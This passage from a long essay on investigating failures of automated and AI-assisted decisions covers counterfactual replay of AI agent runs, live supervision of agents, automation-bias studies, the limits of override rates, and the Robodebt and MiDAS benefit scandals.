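That figure looks more precise than it is. The clinician was simulated, and a single number set how readily she trusted the AI. Different causal models can also fit the same observations but give different answers about what would have happened, so the researchers had to make an assumption about how chance works to get a single answer. They acknowledge that such assumptions are often violated in practice and suggest calculating upper and lower bounds instead.

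*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also uses simulated sepsis but takes a more cautious approach, testing changed treatments against the least favourable causal model in a set of possible ones. For one patient with a catastrophic outcome, allowing more of the original treatments to change returned the vital signs to normal in more of the simulated futures. An investigator who tests one override at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that nothing would have helped.

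A person may also never get the chance to override anything. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, modelled a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and passes a case to a doctor only when it is unsure. For each wrong diagnosis, they checked whether the doctor working alone would have got it right:

| Would the doctor alone have got it right? | System asked the doctor | System did not ask |
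|---|---|---|
| Yes ("avoidable") | 0 | 73 |
| No ("inevitable") | 2 | 83 |

The doctor saw only 2 of the 158 cases that went wrong, so an investigator who looked only at how well the doctor reviewed cases would have had almost nothing to examine. The useful place to intervene was the threshold at which the system asked for help. Qi and colleagues hold the AI and the designers of that threshold responsible for all 156 cases the doctor didn't see, on the principle that the AI should always consider asking. That may be a reasonable standard for designers, but asking would have changed the outcome in only 73 of those cases.

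The "doctor" was a stronger image-recognition model. The 73 cases therefore show how often one model would have corrected another, and a tired radiologist might have corrected more or fewer.

### Replaying an AI agent's run

With an AI agent, an investigator can sometimes run the counterfactual instead of modelling it, using a method called counterfactual replay. She restores the state just before a chosen step, changes one action and lets the agent continue by itself. If the agent succeeds, she has evidence that a change at that step would have been enough to prevent the failure.

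Several groups developed versions of this in 2026. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the later steps and looks for the smallest repair that makes the run succeed. But agents choose their actions partly at random, so a single rerun may succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the run as a structural causal model, resamples the chosen step from the same agent and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. It also divides credit among steps that matter only in combination. The paper tests the method on artificial cases with known answers.

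Restoring the earlier state is often the difficult part. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) warns that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit the comparison. A text log can show what an agent did, but to replay the run an investigator also needs a snapshot of the environment and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which the log does not contain. The deployer may also have used a model that its provider has since changed or withdrawn.

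### The trouble with naming the decisive step

Before replay became common, researchers mostly tested a diagnosis against a label. A person or a model read a failed run and marked the decisive step, and a diagnosis counted as correct if it named the same step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that ignores the run's contents can do well on some of these tests. On three sets of airline and retail tasks, always naming the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

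The rule works because of how researchers assign labels. In most of these failures, the agent gave up when it could still have reached the goal. Because no earlier step had ruled out success, researchers followed their convention and labeled the point where the agent stopped, which is usually at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif used replay to look for decisive steps. They applied the correct actions after each stage of a failed run and looked for the earliest database change after which those actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. On those failures, the last-step rule did little better than guessing. It also did badly where agents failed in other ways, and was right only 12% of the time on a set of hand-built tests in which several agents work together.

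Blaming whoever handled a file last works much like this rule, since nobody has to read the file to do it.

### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an October preprint, uses replay to score the models that make the diagnoses. It simulates the back office of an online retailer, where AI agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state against what the task required, down to the cent.

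To exclude failures due only to bad luck, the study kept a failed run only if the agent failed the same task in at least two of three fresh attempts, and if restarting the run at its first irreversible action rarely rescued it. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

A second model, the diagnoser, then reads the whole run. It is told that the agent failed but not why, and it must choose one step and a replacement action for it. The software repeats every action before that step and checks that each result matches the original exactly. It then carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. The diagnoser cannot send the agent a message, so it can help only by changing what happens in the simulated office.

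To allow for luck, Canale and Soulis run a paired placebo. They restart the agent at the same step with its own original action, and subtract the success rate they get. They do this five times with each action and call the difference "causal repair":

causal repair = (successes with the replacement action ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5)

The 13 models tested scored between +32.3 and +51.3 percentage points, with Grok 4.7 scoring highest (95% interval +40 to +63). None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order means little. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, possibly because they contained several independent mistakes.

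The placebo matters because restarting can help by itself. When Canale and Soulis only repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Someone who counted raw successes would have wrongly credited these recoveries to good diagnoses.

In the preprint's own results, the placebo removed only 4.5 points from Grok 4.7's raw success rate of 55.8%, although the preprint describes 27.7% as the amount that the placebo removes from every score. The original action at a well-chosen step is often the mistake itself, and repeating it rarely leads to success. This is a good reason to run the placebo at the same step as the proposed fix, as Canale and Soulis did, instead of subtracting one average from every score.

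### Two fixes, one step apart

One of the 62 failures shows how sensitive the result can be. An agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries and tell him about it by email. It issued a series of refunds, the last of them at step 42, sent the email at step 43 and declared the task finished at step 44. The checking program's only complaint was about the email, which was missing or incomplete. These are some of the proposed repairs:

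| Step | Replacement action | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |

Seven of the 13 models proposed an email at step 43 that worked every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund one step earlier, although the original refund was apparently correct, and every run with that change failed. Restarting at step 42 with the original refund would have succeeded three times out of five, presumably because the agent then had to rewrite its email. Gemini's proposed repair was therefore worse than restarting without any change.

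Looking up an order at step 34, nine steps before the faulty email, also helped. Canale and Soulis stress that an effective intervention need not be the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, someone could repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment. Only one of these would match a label, but an investigator who wants to know where someone could have intervened should report both.

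Always choosing the last step did not work well here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the final step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

The scores for single cases are rough. With five runs per action, a score can change only in increments of 20 points. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed every failure a second time, it chose the same step 74% of the time, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average. An investigator with only one failure to explain should ask for several diagnoses and replay each many more than five times.

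These results all come from one simulated office, and 41 of the 62 failures came from the same small model. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, but in 210 attempts they found only three tasks that it failed repeatedly. When they restarted those runs, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Replay is therefore least informative about a capable agent's rare mistakes, because the agent will usually succeed on a rerun no matter what the investigator changes.

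### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model that can explain a failure afterwards could have prevented it. A supervising model monitored each run as it unfolded. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once and was not told whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that were going to succeed.

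On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when intervening after the event and +30.6 when intervening live. Live, it tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. After the event, the model could target the mistake directly.

The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear gap, and Claude Haiku 5.5 even scored slightly higher on the live task. So the study shows that a model can be better at explaining a failure than at preventing it, but not that explaining is generally easier. This matters for how an investigator uses her own findings, because she knows that the decision was wrong, and hindsight can make the right moment to act look obvious. If she identifies a fix after weeks with the file, that shows a chance to intervene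 existed, but not that a reviewer could have recognised it at the time.

### People cannot be replayed

The investigator in the housing case could rerun the assessment software with wages counted by month of work. The woman's monthly income would then be €900, well under the limit of €1,400, and the software would almost certainly no longer recommend stopping her benefit. But the investigator has no way to test what the caseworker would have done if the payroll entries had been on her screen at 10.42 that morning.

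If an AI agent waited for someone's approval at a checkpoint, an investigator can replay the run with each answer the person could have given. Suppose the harm was that the agent deleted files. If the agent still deletes them after a rejection, the person's decision made no difference to the harm, and the investigator doesn't have to guess what the person was thinking. If a rejection would have saved the files, the investigator still has to estimate how likely the person was to reject, given better information or more time.

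Causal models still need this estimate. The sepsis study represented the clinician only as a level of trust, and the pneumonia study replaced the doctor with software. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), an earlier sepsis study from the same line of work, left it to future research to model people whose way of deciding changes over time. Real reviewers do change. For example, a caseworker may read her sixtieth file of the day less carefully than her first.

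Asking the caseworker what she would have done is weak evidence, because she now knows how the case ended. How often similar reviewers catch similar errors is a better guide. Suppose tests with other caseworkers suggest that 60% would have noticed the double payment on the screen, and the office's records show that supervisors sign 80% of rejections. If the two are independent, showing the payroll entries would have saved the benefit in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of such cases. If 65% would have noticed, the figure is 52%. That small difference could decide whether a court finds that the change would probably have helped, so the investigator should report a range and explain where each number came from.

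## Could the reviewer really have overridden the output?

An investigator has to infer from evidence whether the caseworker was able to reject the recommendation. A caseworker may accept a wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. The caseworker may also have been short of time, unable to see the relevant facts, or worried about the next appraisal. An investigator can't tell these explanations apart only from how often caseworkers disagreed with the software.

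### Evidence about the review

Six kinds of evidence are usually worth asking for:

| Evidence | What suggests a nominal review | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Less time than it takes to read the file | Whether a longer review was careful |
| Screens opened | The reviewer never opened the documents that could contradict the output | Whether she knew the facts from elsewhere, such as a phone call |
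| Overrides | None in a period with many known errors | How many errors there were to catch |
| Workload target | Fewer minutes per file than a proper check takes | Whether managers enforced the target |
| Training | No practice with wrong outputs | Whether experience made up for it |
| Treatment of staff who disagreed | Supervisors reversed their overrides or marked them down | Whether this reviewer expected the same |

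It makes sense to check first what the reviewer could see on screen. The housing caseworker could not see the payroll entries, so it hardly matters how long she spent on the file. If the entries had been one click away and she had not opened them in any of her last 300 files, the investigator would need to find out why. She may have trusted the software, or the page may have taken a minute to load.

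Some reported review times are very short. In 2023, ProPublica reported on software that the US health insurer Cigna used to screen claims. It compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for, and company doctors signed off denials in batches. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that average, they could have spent five minutes on at most one claim in 250, and only by spending no time on the rest.

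Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine claims and that the reviews denied no one care because they took place after treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a proposed class action over the system and let other parts go ahead, but this early ruling did not settle what the doctors did.

A workload target can make disagreement costly even if no manager ever objects to it. The housing caseworkers had eight minutes per file. Suppose that rejecting a recommendation takes an extra twenty minutes, because the caseworker has to write a report and find a supervisor to sign it. Someone who rejects three recommendations a day loses an hour and falls at least seven files short of the quota. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore makes it a principle of oversight design that an override should carry no career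 cost under a throughput metric. (Why organisations set such targets is a separate matter, and belongs to the deployment stage.)

Fear can have the same effect as a quota. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. An investigator can check whether this fear was reasonable by following some earlier overrides to see how often supervisors reversed them and how the caseworkers who made them were rated at their next appraisals.

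*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training reviewers on cases where the output is known to be wrong. Test results from this training would show which errors an office's staff could catch, and would be better evidence than a certificate of attendance.

### Why an override rate proves little

Regulators and researchers often look at how frequently reviewers disagree with the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites guidance from European and British data protection authorities under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) similarly judges whether oversight is nominal in six state and county systems by how often reviewers reject the recommendations.

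The trouble is that the right number of overrides depends on the number of errors. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers override 10 recommendations, 8 of them rightly. The override rate is 1%, and the reviewers have caught 16% of the errors. If the system had made only 10 errors, the same 1% could mean perfect review. It could also mean that the reviewers overturned 10 correct recommendations and missed every error:

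| What the reviewers did in 1,000 cases | System errors | Overrides | Right overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught a few errors | 50 | 10 | 8 | 16% | 44 |
| Reviewed perfectly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Overrode only correct outputs | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Overrode very often | 50 | 200 | 40 | 80% | 170 |

The reviewers in the last row would look the most independent, and they caught four-fifths of the errors. But they also overturned 160 correct recommendations and left more than three times as many wrong decisions as the software would have made alone. This could still be worthwhile if a missed error makes someone lose her home and a mistaken override costs the office one month's benefit.

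*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) separates how much people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. In the paper's example, an AI gets 7 of 10 cases right, and a person accepts 7 of its recommendations and overrides 3. If she overrides the three wrong ones, all 10 decisions are correct. If she instead overrides three correct ones and accepts all three wrong ones, only 4 decisions are correct, even though her override rate is still 30%.

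An investigator therefore needs separate override rates for wrong and correct recommendations. In the main example, the reviewers overrode 16% of the wrong recommendations (8 of 50) but only 0.2% of the correct ones (2 of 950), so they were usually right when they disagreed. This pattern suggests that they could recognise at least some errors but checked few files closely, or only acted when an error was obvious, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they lacked the skill.

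To calculate either rate, someone has to find the errors that the reviewers missed. Successful appeals will undercount these errors, so it is better to check a random sample of approved files against the original evidence, such as payslips. In the example, 42 of the 990 approved files contain an error, so a sample of 200 would include about eight of them.

Override rates for a single reviewer need even more care. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and errors are independent, a day's batch of 60 files will contain no errors about 55% of the time, and on those days a perfect reviewer would override nothing. At an error rate of 5%, only about one batch in 22 would have no errors, so a month without an override would be much more suspicious.

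Poland's former scheme for profiling the unemployed shows how other evidence can help to interpret a low override rate. From 2014, job centres used software to sort people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Very accurate software could explain a rate that low, but the reported reasons are more troubling: clerks had little time, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the rules on personal data were in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute, not because clerks rarely changed profiles. The government abolished the scheme in 2019.

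### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Investigators rarely know both which outputs were wrong and what reviewers did with them. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see both. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that calculated a risk score from 1 to 20 to help child welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home reached 18, the case became a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

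For more than a year, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw an incorrect score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Its data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. So they were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, even though that required a supervisor's approval. But they still investigated most of the wrongly marked families.

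The hotline workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the other investigated referrals. The hotline workers seem to have noticed something real that the displayed score didn't reflect.

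A high override rate can also be a misleading sign of independent judgment. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all marked cases and 43% of wrongly marked ones, which is not a large difference. Many of the overrides must therefore have had causes other than workers spotting an error. Some were probably sensible, since workers had to consider more than risk and the county had limited resources for investigations.

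The study has limits as a benchmark. An "error" here is a difference between the displayed score and the tool's own recalculated score, which could itself be a poor prediction. Many of the differences were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions, so they can only suggest why the workers did well. Workers heard the call and could still look up the family's records, which had the correct information even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the study does not show whether people hired later would have done as well.

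The housing caseworker, by contrast, had neither a phone call nor access to the payroll entries.

### Do reviewers notice wrong advice?

In several recent studies, experimenters chose which of the advice given to professionals would be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

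Doctors who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Automation bias may not explain all of this difference. The comparison group had correct advice in all six cases, so the other doctors may have scored lower partly because they had correct advice in fewer cases. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects.

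*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The information on the screen can therefore affect how many errors people catch, although the wide interval means the benefit could be very small.

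Both trials made half the advice wrong, a far higher share than most reviewers would see at work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) studied a more accurate system. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

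In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 changed from right to wrong. An investigator who saw only the assisted readings could easily have blamed the AI's influence for all 93 and concluded that automation bias was severe. In the same trial, 477 readings changed from wrong to right.

An office can collect similar evidence by having reviewers record their own view before the software shows its recommendation. If a caseworker wrote "continue the benefit" and then changed her mind, the investigator can see how the recommendation affected her decision. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, a conceptual paper by Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke with no data, gives another reason to consider this. It argues that when software does the analysis as well as making the recommendation, the reviewer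 has to reason backwards from its conclusion and can become a passive supervisor. A drawback of recording a view first is that people can become too attached to their first guess.

Other experiments found automation bias less often than the trials with doctors might suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, it occurred about 7% of the time in its purest form. The study did not find that time pressure made it more frequent, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect a change, but time pressure did seem to make the resulting errors worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This opposite tendency, called algorithm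 aversion, can make an override rate look healthy even when reviewers catch few errors.

The effort required to disagree also matters in experiments. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI. When they had to correct any error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more of the incorrect suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. So if one caseworker caught an error that another missed, an investigator should be cautious about concluding that anyone could have caught it.

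Some of the most alarming figures come from an earlier experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced ones rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%.

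Studies may disagree partly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had little stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. But the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were experts too, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes only that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

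A reviewer who notices an error may still let it stand if they have a reason to. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a 2023 experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as other participants followed an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, so they had a financial reason to follow whichever advice seemed accurate. In later interviews, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

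The figures vary too much for an investigator to apply any one of them to a welfare office, so she would still need to test the office's own caseworkers.

### How much of the outcome depended on the reviewer?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much influence a person has over a system's results. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain to happen has an entropy of 0. In the simple case where the software makes a recommendation and a person then decides, the measure is:

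human responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the software's recommendation. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the recommendation, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The model assumes that this remaining uncertainty comes only from the person, so the ratio *H*(*Z* | *Y*)/*H*(*Z*) is her share of the total.

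Suppose the software recommends stopping 500 of 1,000 benefits and continuing the other 500, and caseworkers reverse 5 recommendations of each kind. Half the benefits still stop, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 99% accuracy, which leaves:

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

The caseworkers' share is therefore about 8%. If they reversed 50 recommendations of each kind, an override rate of 10%, their share would be about 47%.

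Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to a person. They found that the person's share was often low, even when she had major functions. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading, because it does not establish how much that human contributes.

The measure describes influence, and influence can be bad. A caseworker who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every file would score 100%, while one who checked every file thoroughly and agreed with a flawless system would score 0%. A caseworker who reversed every recommendation would also score 0%, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision. Interpreting the score, like interpreting an override rate, requires separate evidence about which decisions were right.

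The score is also an average over many cases. Douer and Meyer designed it to help people compare systems before using them. They contrast it with a retrospective score that uses the same 1/(*k* + 1) formula as Chockler and Halpern's and applies to one known set of actions. Their score also assumes that the system and the people behave the same way over time, but caseworkers behave differently when they are tired. An investigator could use a score of 8% to question an office's claim that caseworkers made the decisions, but not to assign a caseworker 8% of the blame for one woman's eviction.

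### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Green thinks that governments have relied on human review without good reason. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on how people should oversee government algorithms when a decision is made. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require human discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

He argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and neither explanations nor training has solved the problem. The policies therefore make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and can blame her when she doesn't. This could create a moral crumple zone before the software is even used.

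One of his examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy or fairness, it should have kept the scores out of court until the tool improved. He also describes an Austrian employment agency that praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when critics objected, called it a mere "second opinion".

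The hotline workers in Allegheny County are a counterexample. Green acknowledges that they overrode many errors, but he contrasts this with evidence that wrong outputs made experts' judgements worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also reports mixed results. In one trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and a 2025 study found that some judges did better than the algorithm.

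Green argues persuasively that an agency should have to prove that its proposed oversight works. Allegheny's workers did well under particular conditions, and an agency can't assume that its own staff will do the same with less information and no experience of working without the software. Even in Allegheny, most of the wrongly marked families faced an investigation. But the same study suggests that review still helped, because full automation would have let more of the faulty scores through. Green doesn't recommend full automation. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the oversight works, and to get public approval before it starts.

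Few agencies have had to meet that standard, but an investigator can still ask for the evidence. If the welfare office never tested whether caseworkers could spot a wrong recommendation, it had no basis for listing them as a safeguard. Whoever approved the software could have checked for such a test before caseworkers started using it.

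## How is the capacity to intervene lost before a case is reviewed?

Decisions an organisation makes months or years before a case arrives can determine whether any reviewer will be able to help. In the housing example, managers had abolished the phone call and a designer had left out the payroll entries before the woman's employer paid her late. Official inquiries and reviews have traced this kind of loss in three real benefits systems: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in the US state of Michigan, and childcare benefit in the Netherlands.

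Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, and did not use machine learning. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt called its automation "extremely rigid", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. But people lost the chance to intervene because of staffing, letters, legal advice and contracts, which can fail in the same way whatever kind of software produces the output. AI may make matters worse. Lawyers could tell from a short description of Robodebt that its central rule conflicted with the law, whereas a model that learns from examples may have no such rule for them to read.

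### Removing the person who checked

Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and aimed to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The software compared that total with what she had reported. If she didn't explain a difference, it divided the total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as her actual income.

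Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 total over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each. The software would count A$1,000 of income in fortnights when she had earned nothing, and could bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

Tax data was already matched with benefit records before Robodebt. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), explains that officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, chosen as the most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it.

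The planned savings depended on this change. The government intended to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 43 years at the old rate. To keep the officer's check, it would have had to hire a huge number of staff or give up most of the savings. Investigators trying to establish when such a check disappeared should therefore read the budget proposal as well as the software's specification. Uber's managers made a similar trade-off when they removed the second operator from their test cars.

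Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software could issue a fraud finding and a repayment demand, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, without anyone at the agency reading the claimant's file. Agency staff later re-examined these findings. In a first batch of 22,427 fully automated findings, they found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. By August 2017 the agency had extended the review, and the error rate was 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for 22,589 in which an employee was involved.

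These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims, and they leave out any fraud the software missed. The agency was also reviewing its own findings. A reversal meant the agency no longer believed the person had committed fraud, though she might still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. The lower rate for findings with some human involvement may mean employees caught errors, but the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Even a 44% reversal rate is far too high for a check that can lead to a fraud penalty.

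### Warnings that led nowhere

People warned about Robodebt before it started and throughout its life. Two departments were responsible for it. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services looked after benefits policy and law. These were the main chances to stop it:

| When | What happened | Who could have acted | Why the scheme continued |
|---|---|---|---|
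| November 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that averaging might not fit the law | Both departments | Human Services kept developing the idea |
| February 2015 | A minute told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation | The Minister for Social Services | He approved further work, including on the legislation |
| March 2015 | The budget proposal left out averaging and said that no legislation was needed | The officials who wrote and cleared it; Cabinet | Ministers relied on the departments |
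| 2015 | Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact | Managers at Human Services | They launched the full scheme in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and welfare groups reported plainly wrong debts | Ministers and heads of department | The government defended the scheme in public |
| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman investigated | Social Services officials; the Ombudsman | Officials gave a false explanation, and he didn't question averaging's legality in his report |
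| Various dates | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Human Services | It corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Social Services | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March to November 2019 | Government lawyers, then the Solicitor-General, found no legal basis for such debts | Ministers and both departments | The government stopped relying on averaging alone |

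Most of these dates and findings come from the overview that barnoldlaw reproduces. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the Commission found no evidence that Human Services received the first warning, the November 2014 advice, at the time. By January 2015, though, Human Services had told its minister in a brief that averaging might need a change in the law.

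A warning can also reach the right person in a form that is easy to ignore. The law firm's advice was still a draft, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions that cancelled debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they hadn't, and that a replacement tribunal publish significant decisions. It also recommended that proposals sent to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need legislation.

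The evidence behind this reconstruction came from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. Even so, the Commission had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to rely heavily on emails, briefs and other papers.

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later reconstructed some of the same events in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It investigated the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, using the earlier evidence and more than 40 witnesses, and found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services officers in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

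The agency cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was Minister for Social Services in 2015 and later became prime minister. Its reasons suggest that Cabinet's approval was close to a nominal intervention point. Ministers had the power to refuse the scheme, but the proposal hid the problem. The proposal was one of 51 from the same portfolio, and the committee worked mostly from summaries, in meetings of four to six hours over six to eight weeks. Morrison knew more than his colleagues because he had signed the February minute. The agency concluded that if he had asked why the legal position had changed, his department would probably have reassured him.

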